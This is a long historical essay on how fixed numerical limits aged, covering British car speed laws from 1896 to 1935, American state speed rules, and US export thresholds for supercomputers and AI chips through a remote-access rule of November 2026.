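Others wanted a limit of ten miles per hour, which the Central Chamber of Agriculture preferred. Sir James Fergusson answered that coaches used to go faster than that, and that a car could stop more easily than a heavy coach with four horses and no brake. Captain Bethell opposed writing any figure into the Act, saying that the machines would not always weigh three tons and would become lighter and better. A. J. Mundella had made the same case in June, asking the House to keep speed and wheel widths out of the statute so that the rules could change as the invention developed. Luttrell himself had called for flexible powers at that time, because the measure was tentative.

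The Solicitor General came up with the compromise. Section 4 of the *Locomotives on Highways Act 1896* forbids a light locomotive to travel at a greater speed than fourteen miles an hour, "or than any less speed ..." by the Board. The Board then set a general limit of 12 miles per hour. Michael Flavin, an Irish MP, had suggested in the debate that the House split the difference between ten and fourteen, which gives the same figure.

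Modern accounts give the new limit as either 14 or 12 miles per hour. The statute set a ceiling of 14, but drivers had to obey a lower limit of 12. Section 4 gave the power to make this reduction to the Board, a central department, although some accounts say local authorities made it. Councils could ask the Board for local restrictions in crowded or dangerous places, and counties could make byelaws to protect their bridges.

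The Board could quickly lower the limit or restore it to 14 mph, but raising it further required another Act, which Parliament passed in 1903. Bethell's warning applied to this ceiling as it did to any other fixed number.

Chaplin defended the Board's discretion by arguing that the vehicles differed so much. He said that some were very light and could safely go faster, while others ought not to exceed ten miles per hour. The collision measure supports his argument. At 14 miles per hour, a three-ton vehicle would score 588, more than two and a half times the score of the largest traction engine at its own limit, while a car like the Peugeot would score about 127. The statute gave both vehicles the same ceiling, so only the Board could distinguish between them.

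The rest of the Act relied less on numbers. It made a light locomotive a "carriage" under all other law, so motorists came under the existing rules for people who drove horses. They had to carry a lamp at night and a bell or something like it. Extra taxes did depend on weight. According to Hansard, they were two guineas a year for vehicles over one ton and three guineas for those over two. These taxes, charged on top of the ordinary carriage duty, were far less than £10 a county.

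Carriage law also assumed that vehicles were drawn by horses. The Earl of Morley pointed out that some roads and bridges still charged tolls by the number of horses. The 1861 Act had set separate tolls for engines, so a motor vehicle exempt from it would cross free.

The 1896 Act left vehicles of three tons or more under the older Acts. When Parliament revised the rules for engines in the Locomotives Act 1898, it stated that the new Act did not affect light locomotives, as Commercial Motor explained. An extra hundredweight or two could therefore move a vehicle from one set of laws to the other. This became a problem for makers of motor lorries, and an order of 1904 raised the weight limit for heavy motor cars to five tons.

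### Whether the Acts cost Britain its lead in cars

Britain lost its early lead over France and Germany in motoring before Parliament set any national speed limit, although critics often blame the Locomotive Acts for that loss and for holding back British motoring for thirty years. The lead was in the steam carriages of the 1830s. In his detailed history *The Birth of the British Motor Car* (1982), T. R. Nicholson found that by 1860 nearly all the steam vehicles on the roads were farm engines, with a few private carriages besides. Britain never led in petrol cars.

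Thirty years, counted from 1865, is also too long an estimate of the delay, because firms abroad did not sell petrol cars in any number until about 1890. The Acts could therefore have delayed petrol cars by perhaps six years before the law changed in November 1896.

Those six years did matter. By June 1895 French makers were racing cars over 732 miles, from Paris to Bordeaux and back, while Salomons could not find one British-made vehicle for his exhibition. Chaplin told the Commons that foreigners held all the chief patents. When Harris introduced the 1896 bill, he said the law prevented the use of light locomotives "and consequently the manufacture", according to Hansard. The police might leave Ellis alone, but a firm could hardly build a business on customers who relied on the police not enforcing the law.

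The 1878 relaxation does little to clear the Acts of blame for hindering cars, because the flag was never the main burden and the speed limits remained.

Arguably, the law did more damage earlier, to steam vehicles. Lord Clifden told the Lords in 1896 that he had seen a good many experiments with light road engines thirty or forty years before, which would have been around the time of the first two Acts, and had once ridden in one. If British engineers had continued these experiments, some might have been better placed when petrol engines arrived. But the steam carriages of the 1830s had failed without any national speed limit, so it is far from certain that a more lenient law would have saved their successors.

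The years after 1896 are a partial test of whether the Acts were the main obstacle, because if they were, British firms should have caught up quickly once the Acts were gone. In February 1900 John Montagu, an MP and early motorist, read a paper to the Automobile Club on the state of British manufacture. He blamed poor finance and boards of directors without practical motorists, as Veteran Car Run's *An Interesting Read: Unsound Finance* recounts. He was harshest about Lawson, whose companies had spent their shareholders' money on patents "of little or no value". Montagu said that £500,000 of the Great Horseless Carriage Company's £750,000 capital had gone into Lawson's syndicate.

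Those patents had not even given Lawson the monopoly he wanted. According to Autocar's *The failed domination of the UK car industry*, many were nearly ten years old, and the technology had moved on so fast that none turned out to be a master patent. The syndicate went bankrupt, and its successor failed in 1900.

American firms, like British ones, had sold hardly any cars by 1896, yet within about ten years they were making more than the French. Since a late start could be overcome, finance and management are more plausible explanations for Britain's weakness after 1900 than a law repealed in 1896.

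Still, the two explanations overlap. Lawson could buy the British rights to so many foreign designs partly because British firms had few of their own, and the law had given them little reason to develop any. Some of the money that Montagu saw wasted on patents may therefore count as a cost of the Acts.

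## How car speed limits were revised and abandoned, 1896 to 1935

The Motor Car Act 1903 raised the British speed limit for cars from 14 miles per hour, set in 1896, to 20. Parliament set the Act to expire after three years, at the end of 1906, and expected to return to the subject by then, but the limit lasted until 31 December 1930. For the next four years cars had no general speed limit, and in March 1935 a limit of 30 miles per hour came into force in built-up areas.

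### A three-year Act

The 1903 bill began in the Lords, who passed it without a numerical speed limit. According to Hansard, Earl Russell recalled in 1907 that the Commons had added one, and that the Lords had no time to discuss the Commons' changes before the session ended in August.

Motorists disagreed about whether to accept a speed limit. John Montagu, who chaired the Automobile Club's working group on the bill, was willing to accept one. The club's chairman, Roger Wallace, opposed any limit and called Montagu a traitor. The club's secretary publicly proposed a compromise of 25 miles per hour without authorisation.

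The limit of 20 miles per hour was therefore a political bargain, and many cars could already exceed it. It still depended on the cars of 1903, because the danger of a car at that speed depends on how quickly it can stop. According to Hansard, an MP named Raper asked the Minister of Transport in 1920 whether he knew that braking power had improved by 300 per cent since the law came in.

Other parts of the Act did not depend on speed. Owners had to register their cars with a council and display the number. Drivers needed a licence, which cost five shillings and required no test. The minimum age was 17, or 14 for motorcycles. Section 1 made reckless or dangerous driving an offence, which courts were to judge by the circumstances (*Motor Car Act 1903*, vLex).

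Local authorities could obtain lower limits in particular places after an inquiry, and had to put up signs there. A circular of 1904 prescribed a red disc for prohibitions, a white ring for speed limits and a red triangle for warnings. Modern British road signs developed from these.

The fine for speeding was up to £10, rising to £50 for a third offence. But a court could not suspend a driver's licence for a first or second offence of speeding alone. Parliament apparently considered speeding less serious than dangerous driving.

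### The Royal Commission and the annual renewals

In 1905 the government appointed a Royal Commission under Lord Selby to advise on what should replace the Act. The commission held 40 sittings and examined 120 witnesses, according to Hansard.

Much of the evidence concerned the roads. *Royal conclusions*, Patric Cunnane's history for the trade journal Commercial Motor, describes the County Councils Association's complaint about a haulier whose vehicles had narrow iron tyres. The vehicles made 22 journeys a day over six miles between Blackburn and Preston, and in three months did £9,000 of damage that the council could not recover. The haulier's founder, who by 1906 was editing Commercial Motor, replied in its pages that a properly built road would have survived.

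The Commission reported in July 1906 and recommended abolishing the 20 miles per hour limit. Local authorities would instead set and signpost a limit of 12 miles per hour in towns and villages and at dangerous corners and steep hills (The Spectator, 1906). The head of the Metropolitan Police and an official of the Local Government Board dissented (The Spectator, 1906).

Before the report appeared, ministers had told the Lords that they would renew the 1903 Act for a year. They used the Expiring Laws Continuance Act, an annual statute that extended a list of temporary laws. In July 1907 Russell asked what had become of the Commission's advice. He said there was always a danger that a temporary Act would be renewed this way until it became permanent.

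The government's spokesman, Lord Allendale, agreed with much of the case against the limit but said the country was divided and the commissioners had not been unanimous. He also saw an advantage in the delay, because the use of cars was still growing and a law made later, with more experience, would be more likely to last. This is a sensible reason to wait a year or two, but it applies equally in every later year while the technology keeps changing.

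Montagu, by then in the Lords, doubted that the Commons would pass any bill without a speed limit. He expected a new law to raise the limit to 25 or 30 mph but greatly increase the penalties, so many of his fellow motorists preferred to "let sleeping dogs lie". Russell worried that ministers would take up the Commission's proposals for taxing cars and ignore the rest. In 1909 the Chancellor, David Lloyd George, introduced a graduated licence duty and a petrol tax to pay for roads, but did not change the speed limit.

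A departmental committee returned to the subject after the First World War, and in March 1922 it dealt with proposals to replace the speed limit with heavier penalties for dangerous driving. In November, according to Hansard, a junior transport minister, Wilfrid Ashley, told the Commons that the report was "still under consideration".

By then Parliament had made the Act permanent. A select committee had found that annual renewal did little to make Parliament reconsider the laws it renewed. An MP could propose dropping an Act from the list of Acts to be renewed or adding one, but could not propose amending an Act, and the renewal bill always came late in the session. The committee concluded, in a passage quoted in Hansard, that the system let experimental laws continue "without either suitable amendment or adequate discussion".

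The committee recommended making permanent any long-renewed Act that was not obsolete. The transport ministry had repeatedly admitted that the Motor Car Act was obsolete, and its junior minister tried to keep the Act on yearly renewal. The committee's chairman objected that the same argument would apply to almost every law on the list. According to Hansard, the junior minister gave way, saying that doing so had "no serious effect" because a new bill was on its way, though the bill in fact took eight more years.

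Ireland, a rough comparison, replaced the same Act later than Britain did. In 1924 a member of the Irish parliament, the Oireachtas, moved to keep renewing it yearly rather than make it permanent. The Irish Free State renewed it every year until replacing it in 1933.

The power to amend seems to have mattered more than the expiry date. The minister could set the limits for heavy vehicles by regulation, and in October 1928 he raised the limit for heavy motor cars, which included buses and coaches, according to Commercial Motor's *Comments upon the Report of the Royal Commission*. Only a new Act could raise the 20 mph limit for cars, and that limit remained even though the ministry had called it obsolete.

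### Police traps and open disobedience

Under the 1903 Act, a court could not convict a driver of exceeding 20 miles per hour on one witness's opinion of the speed alone. The police therefore began timing cars over a measured distance, in what Solicitors Journal calls "the dreaded police trap". A car travelling at 20 miles per hour covers a furlong (an eighth of a mile) in 22.5 seconds, so a car that took 18 seconds was travelling at 25.

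In the 1907 debate Russell complained that police hid in hedges beside the most open roads and left the villages unguarded. East Sussex had bought an electric timing apparatus that had earned back its cost many times over. Police could collect fines most easily on empty roads, where driving at 25 miles per hour broke the limit but might harm nobody. In a village, driving at 19 could be reckless and still within the limit, so the police had to prove dangerous driving, which was harder than timing a car.

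In 1905 a group of motorists founded the Automobile Association, whose scouts cycled along main roads and warned drivers about police speed traps. Around 1910 the courts held that giving such a warning could be obstructing the police. The association then had its scouts salute every member who passed, and advised members to stop and ask why if a scout did not salute.

Britain had about 8,000 private cars in 1904 and just over a million in 1930. As the number grew, drivers came to break the speed limits routinely and fairly openly. In 1922 a member told the Commons that Viscount Curzon, an MP who campaigned against the Act, had been fined 13 times. Curzon asked his colleagues how often they had ridden in a charabanc, an open motor coach, that kept to its limit of 12 miles per hour. By 1930 manufacturers were advertising cars that could reach 70 or 80 miles per hour.

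The Spectator (1929) warned that universal disregard of the motor laws was bringing law itself into contempt, and compared the situation with Prohibition in the United States. More than 6,000 people had died on British roads the year before.

### Abolition in 1930

A 1927 draft bill offered two options, according to Commercial Motor. One confined speed limits to heavy or exceptional vehicles. The other set a limit for cars, with 40 miles per hour under consideration, but let drivers avoid conviction by proving that their speed was safe in the conditions. In July 1929 a second Royal Commission, on transport, recommended that cars and motorcycles should have no speed limit. The Labour government chose to abolish the limit, and Russell, now a minister, took its bill through the Lords.

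Herbert Morrison, the Minister of Transport, told the Commons that the existing limit was "almost universally disregarded", according to Hansard. Nobody expected the police to enforce it, and full enforcement would have made congestion worse. The Act was meant to last three years, so by that measure it was 24 years out of date.

These arguments counted against a limit of 20 miles per hour, but Morrison needed another against a higher limit. He said that if Parliament set a limit of 35 or 40, drivers would treat that as a normal, approved speed, though even five miles per hour could be dangerous on the wrong side of a blind corner. He wanted drivers to judge the circumstances instead.

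Alfred Salter, a Labour MP and doctor, moved an amendment for a limit of 35 mph. According to the figures he gave in Hansard, the number of light cars and motorcycles on Greater London's streets rose by 65 per cent between 1920 and 1926, and the deaths they caused rose by 112 per cent. For heavy and commercial vehicles, the increases were 38 and 48 per cent. He thought it absurd to keep a limit for heavy vehicles and abolish it for cars. His figures suggest that light vehicles were becoming more dangerous, but hardly anyone obeyed the 20 mph limit in those years, so the figures cannot show what an enforced limit would have done.

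Salter's seconder made the better argument that drivers broke the existing limit because it was too low, and that the House should look for one high enough to enforce. Morrison had no direct evidence against this. The Commons rejected the amendment by 180 to 99 in a free vote.

Heavy vehicles kept their limits because they hit harder, were more difficult to control and damaged the road. Morrison added that most of their drivers had employers who might press them to go faster. One MP pointed out that the police could also check a bus company's timetable.

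The Road Traffic Act 1930 abolished the speed limit for cars. Instead, it raised the maximum penalty for dangerous driving to four months in prison and added a lesser offence of careless driving. It also made third-party insurance compulsory, provided for a Highway Code and allowed the government to help pay for police cars and motorcycles.

The Act let the minister vary the remaining limits by regulation if both Houses approved. Ashley, by then a former Minister of Transport in opposition, moved the amendment that added this power. According to Hansard, he argued that no one could know the right speed 10 or 15 years ahead, and that the 1903 Act had left "ridiculous limits" in force because no government could find time to change them. But the minister could not impose a limit on a class of vehicle that had none, so bringing back a limit for cars would require another Act.

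### Road deaths and the 30 mph limit

The speed limit for cars ended on 1 January 1931. Salter had predicted a very considerable increase in deaths. According to official totals, deaths in Great Britain fell at first and then rose to a new peak.

| Year | Road deaths | Limit for cars |
|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 7,305 | 20 mph, widely ignored |
| 1931 | 6,691 | none |
| 1932 | 6,667 | none |
| 1933 | 7,202 | none |
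| 1934 | 7,343 | none |
| 1935 | 6,502 | 30 mph in built-up areas from March |

It is hard to attribute many of these road deaths to the abolition of the speed limit. Deaths fell by about 8 per cent in the first year after abolition, and the total for 1934 was barely above that for 1930, although there were about a quarter more cars. New penalties, insurance and police patrols were introduced at the same time, and Britain was in an economic slump. The figures are consistent with Morrison's prediction, recorded in Hansard, that abolition alone would make no difference to how people drove.

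More than 7,000 people a year were still dying. During the final debate in 1930, the MP Hall-Caine had asked Morrison to propose a new limit if deaths increased. A new government proposed one in 1934, in a bill that also introduced driving tests, which Morrison had refused to include. The speed limit was not a party question, and one speaker in Hansard's *Road Traffic Bill* told members they could support it without fear of their own side. Commercial Motor's *Road Transport Activities* (1934) reported that the Commons passed the bill at the end of June and that it required local authorities to put up the signs.

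The new limit of 30 miles per hour applied in built-up areas, which the Act identified by street lamps no more than 200 yards apart. As in the Royal Commission's 1906 plan, there was a limit where people lived but no general limit on the open road, though the plan had proposed 12 miles per hour. Deaths in 1935 were about 11 per cent lower than in 1934. New drivers also had to pass a test from June 1935, so the limit may not explain the whole fall.

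Parliament again made the limit temporary and renewed it annually, until an Act of 1956 made it permanent.

### Speed laws in the American states

Vermont passed a law in 1894 that required someone to go at least an eighth of a mile (220 yards) ahead of any steam-driven vehicle except road rollers. The British Act of 1865 had required 60 yards. The Vermont law did not cover petrol or electric cars, and the legislature repealed it after two years.

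In 1901 Connecticut became the first state to set speed limits for motor vehicles, at 12 miles per hour in cities and 15 on country roads. Other states soon set their own limits and had to raise them as cars improved.

Many states came to rely on a general duty to drive no faster than is "reasonable and prudent" in the conditions, and some combined it with specific speeds for different kinds of road. In Massachusetts, for example, drivers must keep to a reasonable and proper speed, and exceeding the stated speed for a given kind of road is evidence that they did not. The driver can try to rebut that evidence, much as under the British draft of 1927.

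Montana's experience shows the difficulty of regulating speed without a numerical limit. After Congress ended the national speed limit in 1995, the state went back to requiring only a reasonable and prudent speed for cars in daytime. A driver convicted after police stopped him at 85 miles per hour appealed, and in 1998 the Montana Supreme Court struck the rule down because drivers could not tell from it what speed was illegal. The legislature set a daytime limit of 75 the next year. Kaplow describes this kind of guesswork as a drawback of standards.

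### Which parts lasted

Registration, number plates, driving licences, road signs and an offence of dangerous driving that depends on the circumstances all survived from the 1903 Act. None of them relied on how fast a car could go. The limits of 14 and 20 miles per hour were abandoned because Parliament had applied them to cars on any road and based them on the cars and public attitudes of the time.

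Limits for particular kinds of road have lasted much better. *Speed Limits* (Elizabeth Box, 2012), a review for a motoring research foundation, lists British limits of 70 miles per hour on motorways and rural dual carriageways, 60 on other rural roads and 30 on roads in built-up areas. Box estimates that a car kills about 10 per cent of the pedestrians it hits at 30 miles per hour, and 70 per cent at 50. Better engines do not change how much force a pedestrian can survive. Wales lowered its usual limit in built-up areas to 20 in 2023, although cars had far better brakes than in 1935.

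Drivers still disobey road-based limits. In figures that Box cites, 48 per cent of vehicles in free-flowing traffic exceeded the limit of 30. Some drivers justify speeding by saying that modern cars are safer than those for which the limits were set. Box also found that when an authority changes only the limit, actual speeds usually change by about a quarter as much.

British authorities have partly adapted to this by considering how people already drive when setting local limits. For many years they used the speed that 85 per cent of drivers did not exceed, and since 2006 they have mainly used the average speed. A limit set this way can rise because drivers have become bolder, even if the road is no safer.

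## Performance limits on exported computers and chips, 1990s to 2026

The US government restricts exports of fast computers because foreign militaries can use them to design weapons. At the start of 1994, its rules defined a supercomputer, the most tightly controlled class, as any machine rated at 195 million operations per second or more. By March 2002, the main limit for sales to countries such as China and Russia was 190 billion. Officials had raised the figure seven times in eight years, whereas the British limit of 20 miles per hour for cars had lasted 27 years. In October 2022, the government set new limits for AI chips, and it rewrote them a year later.

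### How officials rated a computer

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies agreed through CoCom, a committee in Paris, on which goods to withhold from the Soviet bloc. In 1984 the United States and Japan, the two main makers of supercomputers, also agreed to coordinate their sales to other countries. The controls were fairly simple at first because few supercomputers existed and American firms made almost all of them, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson's 2006 report for Congress, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*. Much of the worry was about nuclear weapons, because a country that already has data from test explosions can simulate more of them on a fast computer and improve its weapons with fewer tests.

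Officials compared computers of different designs by a single number, *composite theoretical performance*, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994), a rule from the Commerce Department office that ran the controls, sets out three steps. The maker first works out an effective rate for each arithmetic unit from the time it takes to add or multiply, then adjusts that rate for the length of the numbers. A 64-bit unit counts in full and a 32-bit unit at two-thirds, so an effective rate of 300 million operations per second gives a rating of 300 MTOPS for a 64-bit unit and 200 MTOPS for a 32-bit unit. Finally, the maker combines the ratings of all the units.

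A maker could calculate a computer's rating from its design, before selling any machines. But the rating leaves out how quickly the computer fetches data from memory and how well its processors communicate, so two machines with the same rating can perform very differently on real work.

### Lobbying and the first rises

In 1993 the export licensing threshold for ordinary computers was 12.5 MTOPS. According to HPC Select News' *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers* (1993), a home computer costing about $1,000 was roughly the most powerful machine a firm could export without a licence.

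The Computer Systems Policy Project, an alliance of 13 companies including Apple, IBM and Cray Research, sent one chief executive after another to Washington over six weeks. Its lobbyist warned that tens of thousands of new machines would ship that year and flood the Commerce Department with license applications. The chairman of Silicon Graphics raised the matter at a lunch with President Bill Clinton, who then told aides to be bolder. In September the administration proposed raising the ordinary threshold to 500 MTOPS in stages and the definition of a supercomputer to 2,000 MTOPS. HPC Select News reported that lobbyists had asked for these exact figures.

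Japan would not accept a supercomputer threshold above 1,500, so the bureau used that figure in its February 1994 rule and kept negotiating for 2,000.

Officials reviewed the limits again within two years, as they had expected to. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) dropped the word "supercomputer" and sorted countries into four tiers. Close allies in Tier 1 could buy any computer. Tier 2, which included South Korea and most of Latin America, had a limit of 10,000 MTOPS. Tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, had limits of 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones. The government continued to deny computers to Tier 4, the countries it accused of supporting terrorism.

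The bureau chose 7,000 because it expected computers of that power to be widely available within two years. Basing the limit on a forecast gave it some time before it became outdated.

The table gives each step in MTOPS, following the rules in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The first two figures define a supercomputer. The others are the levels above which an exporter needed a licence for a Tier 3 country.

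| Rule published | Main limit | Military buyers | Advance notice required above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1994 | 195 | no separate limit | none |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | no separate limit | none |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 | 2,000, from February 1998 |
| August 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500, from 23 January 2000 | 6,500, from 23 January 2000 |
| March 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500, from 14 August 2000 | 12,500, from 14 August 2000 |
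| October 2000 | 28,000 | same as main limit | 28,000, from 26 February 2001 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | same as main limit | 85,000, from 20 March 2001 |
| March 2002 | 190,000 | same as main limit | 190,000, from 3 March 2002 |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops (new measure) | same as main limit | same as main limit |

From 1994 to 2002 the limit doubled about every ten months on average. Desktop computers improved more slowly. The Arms Control Association put desktops with Intel's Pentium III at about 1,300 MTOPS in 1999, and McLoughlin and Fergusson put most new desktops at between 6,000 and 12,000 in 2004, so desktop performance doubled roughly every two years. The limit rose faster largely because officials were also allowing for machines that combined many processors.

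### The 1998 law and its waiting period

Exporters soon misused the freedom the 1996 rule gave them. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), records that 17 computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid an $8.5 million fine. Another American computer turned up at a Chinese military research institute.

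Congress responded in November 1997 with a section of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 1998. Anyone exporting a computer rated above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country had to notify the Commerce Department first. If any of several departments objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. Commerce officials also had to visit each of these computers after delivery. McLoughlin and Fergusson present the Act partly as a response to the Cox Committee, which investigated transfers of technology to China, but the House created that committee in 1998, after the Act had passed.

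The president could raise the notice level only 180 days after sending Congress a report on the availability of comparable computers abroad, their possible military uses and the effect on national security. The administration could raise the licence limit for civilian buyers without this wait. In practice, the wait did delay increases in the limit for military buyers, because officials moved that limit in step with the notice level.

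In July 1999 the Clinton administration promised to review the limits every six months. New notice levels took effect only after a wait of about six months, by which time they were out of date. The level of 12,500 took effect on 14 August 2000, eleven days after Clinton had announced its replacement, 28,000. The replacement took effect on 26 February 2001 and lasted 22 days.

Congress shortened the wait to 60 days in October 2000. The wait did not block any of the increases in the table. From March 2001 the notice level equalled the licence limit, so every export that needed notice also needed a licence. The inspections had longer-lasting effects, and in January 2002 an official told Congress of a backlog of about 700, some of them for computers no longer advanced enough to control.

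In January 2001 Clinton said he favoured ending controls on fast computers, but the Act required him to keep them. The House voted down a repeal in May 2003 by 217 to 207.

### The Power Mac G4

Apple released the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, on 31 August 1999. The technology website TechJunkie puts the 450-megahertz version at 2,775 MTOPS, above the notice level. In October, Asiaweek's *iMac, G3, But No G4?* (1999) reported that the G4 was missing from a launch of new Apple products, and that Apple was not optimistic about a quick solution for countries such as China, Vietnam and Pakistan. Apple used the problem in an advertisement. According to Pessimists Archive's *This week the Macintosh turned 40*, the narrator said that the government had classified a personal computer as a weapon for the first time, and called Pentium PCs "harmless".

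Popular accounts overstate the export rules. Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban* describes a Pentagon ban on sales in 50 countries. Tier 3 did contain about fifty countries, including Israel and Vanuatu, but the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) had raised the civilian limit to 12,300 MTOPS four weeks before the G4 came out. Apple could sell one to a civilian in Beijing without a licence if it notified the Commerce Department and nobody objected within ten days. Only military buyers and weapons projects needed a licence. Apple also advertised that the government classified the G4 as a supercomputer, though the bureau had removed that term from its rules in 1996.

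The difference was probably small for a shop. Every sale required a form identifying the buyer, a report after shipment and eventually a visit from an official, which was impractical for a retailer selling desktop computers.

The waiting period caused the problem. The administration had announced the higher notice level of 6,500 in July, nearly two months before the launch. If it had taken effect at once, as the civilian limit did, the G4 would have been below it from the first day. Intel expected to release chips above 5,000 MTOPS the next year, so other makers of personal computers would have faced the same obstacle if the level had stayed at 2,000.

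### Clusters and 32-processor servers

By the late 1990s a buyer could also get around the limit by linking several permitted computers into a cluster to share one task. Some machines also let their owners add processors later without the maker's knowledge. A limit on each computer sold could not easily prevent either. GAO suggested that officials might rate a machine at the highest level to which its owner could upgrade it. When it asked agencies for cases in which countries of concern had upgraded American machines beyond the limit, they had none. The Cox Committee, however, reported that Chinese users were clustering less powerful machines.

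The government responded by raising the limit from 28,000 to 85,000 MTOPS in January 2001. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) cited the computing power that users could get by clustering personal computers as a reason.

In January 2002 President George W. Bush's administration announced the next increase, to 190,000 MTOPS, which was about the rating of a popular type of server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors. According to IT World Canada's *GAO*, officials told Congress that such machines would flood the market early that year, and that other countries would supply them if American firms did not. GAO examined the administration's report to Congress and found that it did not adequately justify the increase.

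MTOPS lasted only a few years longer. GAO, a defence advisory board and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, had all called for an end to it. The Center argued that no single figure could describe a networked system. Supporters replied that an imperfect measure was better than none. In April 2006 the government replaced the formula but still relied on a single performance figure (Federal Register, *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance*, 2006). The new unit, the weighted teraflop, counts trillions of 64-bit floating-point operations per second and gives more weight to processors built to handle long lists of numbers.

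### Availability or danger

Officials kept the limits usable for a decade because they could change them by regulation, which British ministers could not do with the 20 mph limit. The changes took effect without prior public comment, and officials only had to report them to Congress. Approved licences for fast computers also fell, from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, according to GAO.

In its audits, GAO questioned the basis for the 1996 limits, which relied heavily on a Stanford University study. The study concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already impossible to control. GAO found no empirical evidence for this in the study, and officials could not explain why they had chosen a limit of 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers. The study was also supposed to assess what countries of concern could do with the machines, but its principal author said the government had too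 little data for this.

GAO also found that subsidiaries of American companies dominated sales abroad, and that Russia, China and India could build only small numbers of weaker machines. American exports had therefore partly created the wide availability that justified each rise in the limits. The Commerce Department replied that foreign supply was an outdated Cold War test because markets had become global. GAO was right that foreign rivals were not yet a serious source, but the department's position also had merit, because a small computer sold by the thousands through resellers is very hard to trace, whoever makes it.

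Fast computers did not become less useful for weapons work as they became common. An Energy Department study of June 1998 found that India and Pakistan, which had just tested nuclear devices, might now make better use of computers rated between 1,000 and 4,000 MTOPS. Such computers were just as useful for nuclear weapons work in 2002, when the limit was 190,000 MTOPS. Raising the limit often kept ordinary computers free of controls, but each rise also released machines that could still help a weapons programme. Officials may have had no better choice, though the GAO reviews suggest that they never really checked whether they had one. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the latest report to Congress still did not fully address what the 1998 law required.

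Sastry and colleagues recommend that governments periodically review which computing technologies they control. The history of MTOPS limits suggests that these reviews should cover both what is for sale and what people can do with it.

### The chip rules of 2022 and 2023

The 2006 formula suited physics simulations, which need 64-bit numbers. AI training mostly uses shorter ones. Nvidia's A100 chip, for example, performs 9.7 trillion 64-bit operations per second but 312 trillion 16-bit ones. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, as the export bureau was now called, introduced limits for individual chips, using a measure that took account of the length of the numbers.

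The measure, later named *total processing performance* (TPP), multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation, and takes the highest result. For the A100, 64-bit arithmetic gives 9.7 × 64, or about 621, and 16-bit arithmetic gives 312 × 16, or 4,992, which is the chip's TPP.

Under the 2022 rule, exporting a chip to China required a licence, which the government would normally refuse, if the chip had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The A100's interconnect speed was exactly 600 gigabytes per second. The speed threshold addressed clustering, which the MTOPS limits had not covered.

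Nvidia responded within weeks with the A800, which had the same processing performance and an interconnect speed of 400. In 2023 it released the H800, a version of the newer and much faster H100 with the interconnect speed reduced from 900 to 400. Both were legal to sell in China. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

In October 2023 the bureau dropped the interconnect test and required a licence for any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. Under a second test, a chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 needed a licence if its *performance density* (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) was 5.92 or more.

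The density test stops chipmakers from avoiding the TPP limit by splitting a chip into smaller ones. An A100 has a TPP of 4,992 and an area of 826 square millimetres, so its density is 6.04. If a maker sold the design as two separate halves, each would have a TPP of 2,496, well under the 4,800 limit, and a buyer could link them again. But each half would have the same density of 6.04, so it would still need a licence.

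| Nvidia chip | TPP | Interconnect (GB per second) | Density | Licence for China, 2022 rule | Licence for China, 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | yes | yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | no | yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 19 | no | yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | no | no |

Nvidia designed the H20 after the second rule. The bureau had also set a lower band of control, for chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20 fell outside this band because its TPP was 2,368 and its density was just under 3.2. Interconnect speed was no longer a criterion, so Nvidia could make the H20's more than twice the A800's.

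Gina Raimondo, the Commerce Secretary, warned in December 2023 that if a chip were redesigned around a cutoff, she would control it the next day. The government did not require an export licence for Nvidia's H20 until April 2025, when it imposed the requirement by writing to the company. The requirement also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth, which the 2023 thresholds did not measure.

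Nvidia broke no rule with any of these chips. Engineers can design chips to match any published cutoff, and a company with a large market abroad has a strong incentive to sell as much performance as the rules allow. Frequent revisions limited how long each design stayed profitable, but engineers could design to each new cutoff.

Some later changes loosened the rules. In January 2026 the bureau agreed to consider licences for China case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth under a set limit. Nvidia's H200, with a TPP of about 15,800, qualified for this review.

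### Remote computing and the rule of November 2026

Export limits apply to where a chip is shipped, so a Chinese company could avoid them by renting remote access to chips in another country. In August 2026 Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* described official plans to stop such access through data centres in Thailand and Singapore. In March the Commerce Department had withdrawn an earlier proposal for tiered chip licences after little more than a week, under pressure from the AI industry.

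The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes it as an end-use control, which depends on what the buyer will do with the chips. Exporters anywhere in the world need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers data centres that switch to such customers after buying their chips.

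The bureau defined "significant" as more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 2,400 A100s or 760 H800s. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would come to about 32 million TPP. At full speed, chips totaling 12 million TPP would take about five months to perform 10^25 operations, the figure in the EU's AI Act.

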